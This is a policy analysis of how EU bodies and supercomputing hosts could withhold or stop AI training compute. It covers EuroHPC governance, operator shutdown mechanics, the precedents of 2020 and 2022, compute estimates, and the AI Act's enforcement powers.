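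By the same logic, the Commission has a way to refuse computing time on the supercomputers. According to EuroHPC JU's *Documents* page, the Board approves the projects selected for Extreme Scale Access, most recently in November 2026, and for Regular Access, a similar mode for large projects. No project gets its hours until the Board agrees, so the Commission can hold up a list of projects by voting against it. The Board might then drop a disputed project so that the others can go ahead.

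### What the Executive Director can do alone

The Executive Director runs the Joint Undertaking from day to day, signs its contracts and checks that users of the supercomputers keep to their access rights. If the start-up in Lisbon had obtained its hours with a false description of its project, the Director could probably tell the host to stop the job without asking the Board, because the Director would be enforcing conditions that the Board had already adopted.

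The Director's position is weaker if the start-up has broken no rule. Only the Board can change the conditions of access, and the Director must act within its decisions. The Board is probably also the only body that can withdraw an Extreme Scale award, because under EU law the body that took a decision is normally the one that can withdraw it. The Director might ask the host to pause the job while the Board considers the matter.

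The access policy also lets the Director alone allocate computing time for emergencies and crisis management, but the Board must vote to add a new ground for withholding computing time.

At a gigafactory, the Director would presumably send any formal notice to the consortium, because the Hosting Agreement is between the consortium's coordinator and the Joint Undertaking. The governance body could decide that a contract clause applied, but the Joint Undertaking, represented by the Director, is the party that can invoke it.

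The Board can delegate more, because Article 7 allows it to assign any task that the Statutes haven't given to a particular body. It could adopt a standing rule now that lets the Director suspend a user for, say, 14 days on evidence of a serious danger, with the Board confirming or lifting the suspension afterwards. Voting before an emergency would leave time to persuade 20 states. The rule would face the same legal limits as any other new access condition.

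### Whether the Commission can instruct the Joint Undertaking

The Commission can't lawfully order the Director to cut off a user. The Statutes make the Director accountable to the Governing Board and require the Director to act with "complete independence" within the powers of the office. The Board can give the Director guidance, but the Commission needs the states' votes to get it issued.

The Commission has influence over the Director. It draws up the list of candidates, and only the Commission can propose dismissing the Director or extending the four-year term, which the Board can extend once. The Union also pays the Joint Undertaking's administrative costs. The Director would take a telephoned request from the Commission seriously, particularly near the end of a first term, but could refuse it.

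If the Director's post falls vacant, the Commission may appoint one of its own officials as interim Director. In theory, it could create a vacancy by persuading the Board to dismiss an uncooperative Director. But dismissal requires the votes of the Union and 20 states, the same majority the Board needs to adopt a new access condition, so a Commission with those votes could have the Board adopt the condition instead.

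### Calling the Board together

The Board must meet at least twice a year. The Commission, the chair or a majority of the states' representatives can request an extraordinary meeting at any time. The Director can request one only when a member has failed to pay its contribution, so a Director who learned of a dangerous training run would have to ask the chair or the Commission to call the Board.

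The chair convenes the meeting, and the Commission's representative, who is always vice-chair, can take the chair's place if necessary. The Statutes also require that the chairs of the private associations be invited as observers without a vote. The developer under discussion might belong to one of these associations, so the rules on confidentiality and conflicts of interest would matter.

Article 6 sets no notice period and doesn't mention written procedures, in which members vote by message without meeting. It leaves such matters to the Board's Rules of Procedure, which the Board amended for the second time in 2025 (EuroHPC JU, *Documents*). As a rough guide to normal notice, the rules of a similar EU body, the European Cybersecurity Competence Centre, require at least 14 calendar days before each meeting of its governing board (ECCC, 2022). The EuroHPC Board may have a shorter period for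 urgent cases.

The Board can act more often than twice a year. Its decision of 20 December 2024 on the model Hosting Agreements cites others from 10 September, 14 October and 9 December. But those decisions were all part of one planned selection of hosts, and the members knew they were coming.

Written procedures can be very fast once everyone agrees. The Council opened one on the gigafactory regulation on 15 January 2026 and closed it the next day with all delegations in favour. But the states had spent months negotiating the text, so the example is little evidence of how quickly they can reach agreement.

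### From alarm to order

Suppose a developer is using Union hours on JUPITER and the Joint Undertaking receives a credible warning about the developer's model. The table compares an order that the Director can give under existing rules with one that needs a Board meeting. The regulation sets no deadline for any of the steps.

| Step | Director alone | Board meeting | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
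| Check the warning and find a legal ground | 1–3 days | 1–3 days | Estimate |
| Request and convene a meeting | None | 1–2 days | Estimate |
| Give members notice | None | 14 days | Taken from the cybersecurity centre; the Board's own rules decide |
| Hear the user | 1–3 days | During the notice period | Legal duty, estimated length |
| Take the decision | Same day | Same day | Voting majority set by law, timing estimated |
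| Write the reasons and send the order | 1 day | 1–2 days | Legal duty, estimated length |
| **Total** | **3–7 days** | **17–21 days** | |

If the developer had the whole machine for 30 days and the warning came after a week, the Board's order would arrive between day 24 and day 28, when the run was nearly complete and the developer had saved most of its results. The Director's order would arrive between day 10 and day 14. A written procedure that stayed open for one to seven days would cut the time between the warning and the Board's order to between 4 and 14 days.

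A developer warned by a prior hearing can copy its weights and leave. EU courts have accepted a later hearing when suspected terrorists' assets are first frozen, because advance notice would defeat the purpose. The Joint Undertaking could argue by analogy that it should suspend access first and hear the developer immediately afterwards. That would save up to three days on the Director's route but make little difference on the Board's route, where the hearing fits within the notice period.

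At a gigafactory with one funding state, the vote could be much quicker, because two representatives can agree by telephone. The state's representative would probably need a minister's clearance first, which could take from an afternoon to a week. The regulation sets no deadline for the body's decision. All this assumes the contract lets the public side suspend a customer.

If the regulation has to be amended to supply the missing power, the delay is much longer. The Joint Undertaking's *Documents* page lists the proposed gigafactory amendment under 16 July 2025, and the Council adopted it on 16 January 2026. That took six months, even though every member state voted in favour in the end.

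## What happens when a site cuts off a user or shuts down

Agreeing on an order to stop a training run takes days or weeks, but an administrator at the host can carry it out within minutes. In 2020, European computing centres closed whole machines within hours of break-ins to protect their own systems. In 2022, one of them barred users in Russia four days after the EU adopted new sanctions, which bound it directly.

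### How an operator stops a job

Users of a supercomputer log in to a shared server, the login node, and submit a job, which is a program with a request for a number of chips and a maximum running time. Software called a scheduler queues the job and starts it when enough chips are free, so an award of hours doesn't reserve any chips. LUMI warns applicants in a Finnish call for projects that their award is only an upper limit and that they should allow for queuing time.

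Computing centres usually cap the length of a single job, often at a day or two. A month-long training run is therefore a chain of jobs, each loading the weights that the previous one saved. An operator can end the run without interrupting a running job by holding the next one in the queue.

*Discoverer Acceptable Use Policy (AUP)* (Kolev, 2026) describes the layers of control at Discoverer, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Sofia. Each user has a personal account in a central directory, and directory groups determine which of the site's two clusters the user can enter and which project's files they can open. PetaSC, the consortium that runs the site, keeps users' login keys in a store that users can't edit. Jobs run under a project account in Slurm, a widely used scheduler, and users can reach the computing nodes only through Slurm. Operators can intervene at any of these layers, and the effect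 depends on the layer.

| Action | What it stops | What can carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a queued job | The next stage of the run | The job already running |
| Cancel a running job | The computation | The user's login and files |
| Lock one person's login | That person's access | Their running jobs and their colleagues' work |
| Close the project account | All new jobs of the project | Jobs already running, until someone cancels them |
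| Drain the machine | All new jobs, for everyone | Running jobs, until they finish |
| Cut the machine off from the network | Everyone's access from outside | Running jobs |
| Power the machine off | All computing | Nothing, but stored files normally survive |

When an operator cancels a job, Slurm by default signals the program to stop and kills it 30 seconds later. That may be too little time to save a very large model, in which case the developer would lose the work done since the last save, perhaps an hour or two. Locking one person's login does little to stop a team. On LUMI, for example, the project leader can add new members, so the operator would have to close the whole project.

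LUMI divides administrative duties among network, data-centre and system administrators and gives each role only the rights it needs, to reduce risk (LUMI, 2026). A single system administrator could probably cancel a job, but isolating the machine or cutting its power would involve the other teams.

### What the hosts' terms allow

Every user also accepts the host's own terms, which can give the host grounds for cutting off access that the Joint Undertaking's access calls don't. CINECA (2024), the Italian centre that runs Leonardo, bans illegal activity, interference with other users, anything that causes it "material or moral damage", and any use that the EU's AI Act does not allow. The Act prohibits practices such as social scoring, but not training a very capable model. The last ban would therefore apply to a user building a prohibited system, but probably not to the Lisbon start-up whose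 half-trained model turned out to be good at finding security holes.

CINECA notifies a user of an infringement in writing, and can withdraw access if the infringement continues, if it detects others, or if the first is serious enough. Security threats have a shorter process, in which CINECA can suspend a user where necessary and prohibit any application that "in its reasonable opinion" poses a security threat. This rule appears among others that protect CINECA's own system, so it clearly covers a model that attacks Leonardo but less clearly covers one that could attack other people's software. Even so, CINECA would decide first whether the rule applies, and its terms exclude liability for damage from an interruption of access.

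CSC, the Finnish computing centre that hosts LUMI, can suspend or terminate an account without notice if it has a "justified reason to suspect" a breach of the general terms of LUMI (2026). The terms tie each account to the purpose for which the user received it, so CSC could lock the start-up out the same day if it had given a false description of its project. If the description was honest, CSC would have to find some other breach, and the terms don't mention dangerous capabilities.

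An annex on export rules, also from LUMI (2026), treats the computing service as a dual-use item, one with both civilian and military uses. Users must comply with Finnish and EU export rules, and with American ones because the contracts with American suppliers bind LUMI. The June slides for the gigafactories propose a similar duty. CSC must report suspected breaches to the Finnish foreign ministry and suspected crimes to the police. But these rules mostly concern transfers abroad, so a Portuguese company that kept its model in the EU would normally comply with them.

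CSC can change its terms on two weeks' notice, and a user who keeps computing accepts the change. It updated them in February 2026, and LUMI told all users to approve the new version by 12 April or lose access. A host could therefore introduce a safety clause much faster than the Joint Undertaking's Governing Board could, and apply it to projects already under way. But CSC must apply the Joint Undertaking's access rules to the Union's computing hours, so a clause that excluded projects the Joint Undertaking had approved could conflict with those rules. A user who objected would normally have to sue in the District Court of Helsinki under Finnish law, not in the EU courts.

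### What the user keeps

A developer who loses access still has every file it has already copied out. The files are small compared with the effort of producing them. Take a model with 70 billion weights, stored at two bytes each:

70 billion × 2 bytes = 140 gigabytes

To resume training, the developer needs the model's weights and the running averages that the training program uses to adjust each weight. A full checkpoint containing both might take about 12 bytes per weight, or 840 gigabytes for a model with 70 billion weights. A connection of 10 gigabits per second would transfer it in about 11 minutes. A developer with a day's warning therefore has ample time to copy everything, and doesn't need the warning if it already stores its checkpoints elsewhere.

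LUMI doesn't guarantee its backups and recommends that users keep up-to-date copies of anything they can't afford to lose. After CSC closes an account, it will make a reasonable effort to provide a copy of the user's data if the user asks within 90 days. When a project ends, CINECA keeps the username active for a limited period so that the user can download files, then deletes the files. At Discoverer, project leaders have 30 days to move their data out.

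These rules exist to give researchers their data back, and LUMI's terms leave ownership with the user. If a host wanted to keep the weights from their developer, it would need another basis, such as a court order or a police seizure. It would also have to block network access before it cancelled the job or told the user. Hosts watch for unusual transfers. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), Dieter Kranzlmüller, the director of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich, said his staff would notice immediately if large amounts of data left the system without prior arrangement. A team that copied its checkpoints out every night by prior agreement would not stand out.

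### The shutdowns of May 2020

In May 2020, intruders used stolen logins to move from one European computing centre to another. At least a dozen supercomputers shut down, according to the BBC's *Europe's supercomputers hijacked by attackers for crypto mining*. A European security team suspected that the intruders wanted to mine cryptocurrency, but Kranzlmüller considered this unproven.

The University of Edinburgh was among the first sites to cut off users during a crypto-mining attack on European supercomputers. It disabled access to ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, after finding misused accounts, according to a university statement quoted by Paul in *Supercomputers Across Europe Targeted in Crypto-mining Attack*. Data Center Dynamics reported that five clusters in south-west Germany, including Stuttgart's Hawk, closed the same day. Jülich, which now hosts JUPITER, took three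 systems offline later that week. CSCS (2020), the Swiss national supercomputing centre, and KIT (2020), a university in Karlsruhe, published their own reports on the incident after reopening.

| Site | Closed to users | Reopened |
|---|---|---|
| ARCHER, Edinburgh | 11 May | Planned for 22 May |
| Balena, Bath | 13 May | 22 May |
| CSCS, Switzerland | 14 May | By 27 May |
| LRZ, near Munich | Mid-May | After 1 June |
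| Two machines at KIT, Karlsruhe | Mid-May | Mid-June, with restrictions until August |

*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the most detailed record. Davenport led the response at the University of Bath, whose machine, Balena, had 400 users. At 18:04 on 12 May, the system administrator recommended stopping outgoing connections, and Davenport authorised it three minutes later. At 14:40 the next day, the administrator concluded that the intruders had got into Balena. The IT security manager agreed at 15:07, and at 15:27 the administrator told users that the machine was offline. The decision took 47 minutes and involved only a few people. The university's chief executive was "pretty angry" that so little news had reached the top.

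An orderly shutdown would have been much slower. Balena allowed jobs of up to a week, and Davenport notes that waiting for running jobs to finish on such a machine can take a week or more. Reopening was slow too, because nobody at Bath knew exactly how the intruders had broken in. LRZ consulted criminal investigators and its German partner centres before deciding when to let users back. A precautionary closure can therefore leave a developer without access for several weeks, even if the developer has done nothing wrong.

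At LRZ, the machines kept running jobs while they were cut off from the network for more than two weeks. A training run in the same situation could have continued while its developer was locked out, and the finished weights would have stayed inside the centre until staff restored access. To stop the training itself, the operators would also have had to cancel the job.

The centres made these decisions themselves. According to Davenport, the warning reached Edinburgh from Jülich through the German and British branches of Cray, the company that supplied ARCHER. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking already existed but had no supercomputer in operation. Under its later draft hosting contract, a host could presumably still close the machine first and inform the Joint Undertaking afterwards.

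### Russian and Belarusian users after February 2022

The Council of the European Union tightened its sanctions on Russia through Regulation 2022/328 on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. CSC (2022) cited that regulation on 1 March when it barred users in Russian organisations from its computing services. It also blocked all Russian internet addresses, whatever the user's nationality. By 7 March, CSC had extended the address block to Belarus.

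The National Supercomputer Centre in Linköping, Sweden, did not announce its ban until 18 March. In *EU sanctions*, its technical director, Andersson (2022), told users of Berzelius, the centre's AI machine, that people living in Russia or Belarus could no longer use it. Andersson explained that the centre's servers were dual-use goods and that the sanctions also prohibited giving people in Russia access to them. Users who tried to get around the ban would lose their accounts indefinitely. The same regulation led to a ban in Finland after four days and a notice in Sweden after three weeks, which suggests that each centre worked out for itself what the law required.

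EUROfusion, a consortium of fusion laboratories, restricted access to its computers "with immediate effect" for scientists based in Russia and Belarus. The computers included Marconi-Fusion, its share of a CINECA supercomputer. Russian scientists working at its member laboratories kept their access. EUROfusion said it would follow the Commission's position because a Commission grant co-funds it. Of these cases, this is the closest to the Commission cutting off computing time through its funding, although EUROfusion made the decision.

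The Commission also suspended research cooperation with Russia on 4 March, according to its announcement *Commission suspends cooperation with Russia on research and innovation* (2022). In Germany, the federal research ministry directed all research institutes to suspend cooperation with Russian and Belarusian institutes. DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, then closed its facilities to users from those institutes, according to KTH's *DESY facilities restrict access to state institutions in Russia and Belarus* (2022). DESY is not a supercomputing centre, but the directive would also have covered Jülich.

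Neither the Joint Undertaking nor PRACE, which then still reviewed applications, appears to have announced a measure of its own. They may not have needed one, because Russia was not associated with the EU's research programmes and its organisations could hardly have applied for the EU's computing hours.

### A cut that the Joint Undertaking ordered

The Joint Undertaking has had host sites reduce ongoing awards, but only to stop projects from wasting computing time. According to LUMI's *Resource cut-off policy* (2026), a project that has used too little of its award after six months keeps only 60% of the original total. If a project had received 1 million hours and used 300,000, its award would shrink to 600,000, leaving it 300,000 to use. A project that had used more than 40% would lose nothing. Users get at least a month's notice, and industrial projects are exempt.

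The sites introduced the rule gradually. On LUMI, it applied only to awards made from 1 October 2025, and staff postponed it for a month because of problems after an upgrade, according to LUMI's *Resource cutter postponed by 1 month*. The Joint Undertaking can therefore get its hosts to reduce awards through a general rule announced in advance. But the rule affects only projects that use too little computing time, so a developer training a large model at full speed would never trigger it.

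### An order against one lawful project

The shutdowns of 2020 are good evidence of how quickly a host can act when it wants to, but much weaker evidence of what a host would do if the Joint Undertaking told it to stop a single project that had broken no rule. In 2020 the hosts were protecting their own machines, and because they closed them to everyone, they did not have to justify singling out one user.

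The 2022 sanctions singled out users by where they lived or worked, which a host can check from an address or an employer's name. To act against a dangerous model, someone would have to judge what the model could do, and the developer could dispute that judgement. The sanctions also came from a regulation that applied directly to every centre in the EU, including Berzelius, which the Joint Undertaking doesn't own. A letter from the Joint Undertaking about one project would bind a centre only if it rested on the access rules or the Hosting Agreement.

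A host that received such a letter would probably ask for the legal basis in writing, because the developer could sue the host itself in a national court. If the answer satisfied the host, it could end the job the same afternoon. If not, it could keep asking questions while the run continued, and none of these cases shows how long that might last. At Jülich, a request from the German research ministry would probably get a faster response, because the federal government part-owns the centre.

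## How much AI training depends on the public network

If the public side withheld all EuroHPC computing time, it would interrupt several of Europe's open language-model projects, which are run mostly by universities and small companies. It would have little effect on Mistral, Europe's leading AI developer, because the French company trains its models in its own data centres. The gigafactories may attract larger developers, but mostly as customers of the private partners.

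### What developers train on EuroHPC machines

EuroLLM is a family of open language models from a group of European universities and companies. The largest has 22.6 billion weights and covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, according to its technical report, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026). The team trained it on about 4 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It used 400 H100 chips on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, under an Extreme Scale award, according to Hugging Face's *EuroLLM 22B*. A common rule of thumb allows six operations per weight for each token:

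6 × 22.6 billion × 4 trillion ≈ 5.4 × 10²³ operations

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and a large training run might achieve 35% of that. On these assumptions, 400 chips would need about 45 days, or 430,000 GPU hours. The real project probably used more, because teams also run experiments and lose time to faults.

Other language projects have received larger awards. The Decoder's *EuroLingua aims to unite 45 European languages* reported one in 2024, and The Next Web reported the results of an EU competition for start-ups. Participants announced the other awards in the table, in Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025), OpenEuroLLM (2025) and the University of Edinburgh's *Europe takes another step toward AI sovereignty with the launch of EuroLLM-22B*.

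| Project | Purpose | Award | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLingua-GPT | Models with up to 180 billion weights | 8.8 million H100 hours | MareNostrum 5 |
| Large AI Grand Challenge | Models by four start-ups | 8.8 million hours, shared | LUMI, Leonardo |
| EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM | Artificial training text in 40 languages | 3 million GPU hours | Leonardo |
| OpenEuroLLM | Open multilingual models | Over 10 million GPU hours | LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER, MareNostrum 5 |
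| EuroLLM, from 2026 | Adding speech, images and video | 2 million GPU hours | JUPITER |

The EuroLingua award equals about 1,000 H100s running for a year. If one model had used all of it, its training run would have reached about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations, twenty times the estimate for EuroLLM-22B. But the partners planned several models, and the chips in LUMI and Leonardo are older and do less than half the work of an H100 per hour.

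Projects such as EuroLLM, which train their models on the public network, would suffer most if the EU withheld computing power. The EuroLLM team reports that its model is competitive with others of comparable size, so the network can support useful models, though they are far smaller than the largest commercial ones.

### The EU's open frontier model

Article 12b(11) of the Council of the European Union's regulation lets the Joint Undertaking give free Union hours to projects that develop open frontier models. It must choose the projects through an EU-wide competition, and the winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

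The Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which opened in February 2026, fits this description, although EuroHPC JU (2026) presented it as part of an existing EU project called AI-BOOST. In June, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). EUROPA is to build a model with more than 400 billion weights that covers all the official EU languages.

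The prize is up to 2.5% of total EuroHPC computing capacity for one year, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. If that means 2.5% of all the GPUs that EuroHPC JU counted in January, installed or on the way:

57,428 × 2.5% ≈ 1,400 chips ≈ 12.6 million GPU hours in a year

EUROPA could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations if every chip matched an H100. Many chips are slower, so the actual total depends on which machines it gets.

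According to Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres*, Domyn also has a cluster of 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. That is about four times as many chips as the prize provides, and each is faster. If the Joint Undertaking withdrew the prize, Domyn could probably continue on its own machines, although it would have to delay other work.

Using European supercomputers protects EUROPA against a foreign cloud company's decision to cut off access. The European bodies that grant the computing hours could still cut it off, although Clubic presents using them as a way to ensure that nobody can. Domyn's own cluster protects EUROPA against that risk.

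### Where Mistral trains

Mistral had some public help with its first model, Mistral 7B, and thanked the operators of Leonardo for computing resources when it published the model in 2023. Its recent models rely on private machines. It trained Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*.

Mistral Large 4, which has 1 trillion weights, followed in October 2026. The company says it trained the model on 3,800 Blackwell chips in its own European data centres, according to The Tribune's *Mistral launches 1-trillion-parameter Large 4 model, plans open-weight release by month-end*. The Joint Undertaking had no computing hours to withhold from that run. It could also do little to limit the model's use now, because IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026) says the licence lets users download the weights and run them on their own machines.

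Mistral's main site is in Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In May, w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) described it as an existing 40-megawatt training site. Mistral raised USD 830 million for a 44-megawatt centre near Paris with 13,800 Blackwell chips, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. NVIDIA, which supplies the chips, says 18,000 Blackwell systems are already in operation. The two figures may describe different stages of construction, so the lower one is safer to use for comparison.

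A Blackwell chip does about 2.5 times as many operations per second as an H100. Mistral's 13,800 Blackwell chips therefore equal about 34,500 H100s, compared with about 24,000 at JUPITER. They would exceed the 25,000 that a medium gigafactory needs in its first phase. Mistral can already build something close to the first phase of a gigafactory without public bodies buying computing time.

Mistral plans to reach 200 megawatts in Europe by the end of 2027 and up to 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Dagens PS's *Rekord*. At the French site's ratio of chips to power, 1 gigawatt would power about 780,000 H100-equivalents, compared with at least 600,000 in total for the seven gigafactories at full size. But almost none of Mistral's gigawatt exists yet, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*.

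Public institutions have some financial ties to Mistral. The Commission is a founding investor in the Scaleup Europe Fund, which took part in Mistral's latest funding round, and the French state institution Caisse des Dépôts has committed to buying computing capacity from the company. Investors and customers can press a company to change its plans, but a small stake or a purchase doesn't normally give them the right to stop a training run.

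### The share of Europe's computing power

The gigafactory plans allow a rough estimate of how much of Europe's AI computing is public, though no one has published an exact count. Stan reported that the seven sites, with at least 100,000 chips each, would together more than double the EU's AI computing power, which would put today's total below 700,000 chips of the same kind. The 57,428 GPUs on the EuroHPC list would be about 8% of 700,000, or more if the total is lower.

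This estimate is weak. The tender allows medium sites with 75,000 H100-equivalents, which would lower the total, while the older EuroHPC chips each count for less than an H100, which would lower the public share. The estimate also covers only computers in the EU, though European companies can rent chips elsewhere, such as in Texas.

The gap is wider at the level of single clusters. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in 2025 that its Colossus cluster in Memphis had 200,000 GPUs, eight times as many as the largest AI Factories are due to have. American companies have since built larger sites. Even after expanding to 75,000 H100-equivalents, a medium gigafactory would be less than half the size of Colossus in 2025.

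### How long a large training run would take

The same two assumptions, 10¹⁵ operations per second for an H100 and 35% utilisation, show what a full medium gigafactory could do:

75,000 chips × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations a day

The site could repeat the EuroLLM-22B run, at its estimated size, in about six hours. It would reach 10²⁵ operations, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, in about four days. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly the scale of the largest known runs of 2025, would take about 220 days.

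| Computing power | H100-equivalents | Time for 10²⁵ | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Union's half of JUPITER | 12,000 | 28 days | 3.8 years |
| All of JUPITER | 24,000 | 14 days | 1.9 years |
| 17% of a medium gigafactory, phase 1 | 4,250 | 78 days | 10.7 years |
| 17% of a medium gigafactory, full size | 12,750 | 26 days | About 3.5 years |
| A whole medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 4 days | 220 days |
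| The chips that trained Mistral Large 4 | 9,500 | 35 days | 4.8 years |
| Mistral's 13,800 chips near Paris | 34,500 | 10 days | 1.3 years |

At 50% utilisation, all these times would be 30% shorter. The table also assumes that one model gets all the hours and can run efficiently on that many chips, and neither is likely for the Union's share of a gigafactory. In the first contracts for medium sites, about half of the public time is for ready-to-use services. A training run of 10²⁵ operations on the rest would therefore take about five months in phase 1, or longer if the public money buys less than 17% of the site.

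A medium gigafactory at full size would be three times as big as JUPITER, but the Union's maximum share would give it only slightly more computing power to withhold than its half of JUPITER does now. Across seven sites, the Union's share would total up to 102,000 H100-equivalents, but no single site would give public users enough for a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a reasonable time.

A training run of 10²⁵ operations needs about 8 million H100 hours, and the Union has about 105 million hours a year on JUPITER. Even if industry could use only 30% of these, they would cover almost four such runs a year. A European start-up could therefore train a model above the AI Act's threshold on public hours, and the Joint Undertaking would have a real opportunity to refuse it. A developer as large as the biggest American laboratories would be unlikely to apply.

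### What keeps running when the public share stops

If the Union and the host state both stopped allocating their hours at a full-size medium gigafactory, public users would lose up to 34% of the site's capacity. The other 66%, equivalent to 49,500 H100s, would continue to serve the consortium's customers. A private customer using all of those chips could still reach 10²⁵ operations in under a week.

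The consortium might even gain customers. If the Lisbon start-up lost its free hours, it could ask to rent time on the same chips at the commercial price, unless the framework contract banned it from the whole site. If the contract also let the consortium resell idle public hours, withholding public access could increase the computing power available to private developers.

Withholding the public share would most affect those it is meant to help, while a large laboratory that pays for its own computing would lose nothing. Article 12b(15) requires the Governing Board to make the Union's gigafactory hours free for public bodies and for private innovation by small and growing companies. It also requires computing resources to be reserved for EU-funded research projects.

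### Who could go elsewhere

A developer that loses public computing hours needs money, enough chips in one place, and time to move. The gigafactory tender uses invented prices that average EUR 3 per chip-hour. The costs below are only a guide because real prices vary with the chip, contract length and provider. The switching times are estimates.

| | Small firm | University project | Large laboratory |
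|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Lisbon start-up, 400,000 GPU hours | OpenEuroLLM, 10 million GPU hours | One run of 10²⁵ operations, 8 million H100 hours |
| Cost at EUR 3 an hour | EUR 1.2 million | EUR 30 million | EUR 24 million |
| Chips needed to finish in three months | About 180 | About 4,600 | About 3,600 |
| Likely source | Commercial cloud | Another public computer, or a new grant | Its own cluster or a reserved cloud |
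| Time to switch | Days or weeks, if it has the money | Months, mostly to find funding | Days on its own cluster, months for a new one |

Paying for 180 chips is a bigger problem for the start-up than finding them. EUR 1.2 million could be most of a young company's budget, so a refusal might end the project even though the chips are available. An investor could provide the money within weeks, and a model that had just shown an unusual ability to find security holes might attract one.

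A university project usually can't raise private money so easily, and public procurement rules may require a tender before it buys a large amount of cloud computing. Even modest projects face this problem. EuroHPC JU's *EuroDistil* describes a team that asked for about 360,000 GPU hours on MareNostrum 5 to train a model with 3 billion weights to imitate larger ones. Buying those hours at EUR 3 each would cost about EUR 1.1 million. OpenEuroLLM's hours would be harder to replace. They are spread over four EuroHPC machines, which helps if one host shuts down but not if the Joint Undertaking withdraws access to all four.

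Software differences can slow a move from one machine to another. LUMI has AMD chips, while the other three machines that OpenEuroLLM uses have Nvidia chips. A team that has worked only with AMD chips might need several weeks to adapt and test its code on Nvidia ones. OpenEuroLLM has computing hours on both kinds, so it may need less time.

A large laboratory is in a stronger position because it can pay and often has chips already. Mistral could move work between its own machines, and Domyn has its Blackwell cluster. A laboratory that rented all its capacity at one gigafactory would find it harder to move, because few providers have thousands of modern chips free at short notice. Its new host might also demand a contract of several years. Stanciuc reports that Mistral's customers have committed to buying computing time for about five years with no early exit.

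A public body that wanted to restrain only the most capable models would therefore have leverage mostly over users who don't build them. The exception would be a small team that used its free computing time to build a dangerous model.

### Whether the gigafactories will attract more training

The public network could matter more in the 2030s if European developers moved their training to the gigafactories. The evidence of demand is mixed.

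Mistral's advance sales are the best sign that large European companies will pay for computing in Europe. ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, Caisse des Dépôts and CMA CGM have committed to buying capacity that Mistral mostly hasn't built. If similar companies want more than Mistral can supply, the gigafactory consortia could find customers too.

But Stanciuc notes that ASML also led Mistral's 2025 funding round, so its order is weaker evidence of open-market demand than an order from an unconnected company. Caisse des Dépôts belongs to the French state. The customers can spend their commitments on any of Mistral's computing products, including those for running finished models, so their orders don't show that they want to train their own models. Some gigafactory bidders doubt that there is demand for such training.

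Demand for free public computing is easier to show. Between the end of 2021 and January 2026, EuroHPC JU awarded 145 million node hours to 2,334 projects. That total covers every field of science, however, and researchers who accept free hours might not pay a gigafactory's prices.

The capacity of the planned sites also looks large beside Europe's current training needs. At full size and 35% utilisation, seven gigafactories could perform about 6.6 × 10²⁷ operations a year, enough for 13 training runs of 5 × 10²⁶. The 3,800 chips that trained Mistral Large 4 would need almost five years for one such run, so training that model must have taken far less computation. Unless European developers increase their training enormously, the consortia will have to fill much of their capacity with foreign laboratories or with customers who run finished models. The public side has its clearest veto over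 the foreign laboratories, because a company that only runs finished models has no training run to stop.

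## How this compares with the powers over private clusters

The Commission has wider legal powers over a company that sells AI models in Europe than over a customer of a gigafactory, but it can use most of them only once the model is on the market. The Joint Undertaking, by contrast, can turn a developer away before training starts, but only if the developer asks it for computing hours.

### The AI Act's rules for large models

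The Commission's powers come from the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their products. These rules apply to the provider, meaning whoever develops a model and places it on the EU market, wherever the computers are. They place no duties on the operator of the data centre.

Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A provider of a model with "systemic risk" must also test it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model and its hardware. Article 51 presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate models below that threshold. The Commission counts chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control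 among the systemic risks, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

EUROPA might cross the threshold using only the public computing time it won as a prize. The Commission would then be supervising a model whose developer it had chosen.

### What the Commission can do since August

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, through a department called the AI Office.

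| Article | Power | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | To check whether a provider complies |
| 92 | Evaluate the model, with outside experts if needed | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require the provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | For risk reduction, after an evaluation that raises serious concern |
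| 101 | Fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher | After a breach, including a refusal to cooperate |

A laboratory with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could face a fine of up to EUR 600 million. The Lisbon start-up could face one of up to EUR 15 million, more than twelve times the commercial price of the computing hours it wanted, although any fine must be proportionate.

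The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, while *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by the lawyer Mätzler, gives 24 August. One set covered the safety, security and outside testing of advanced models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

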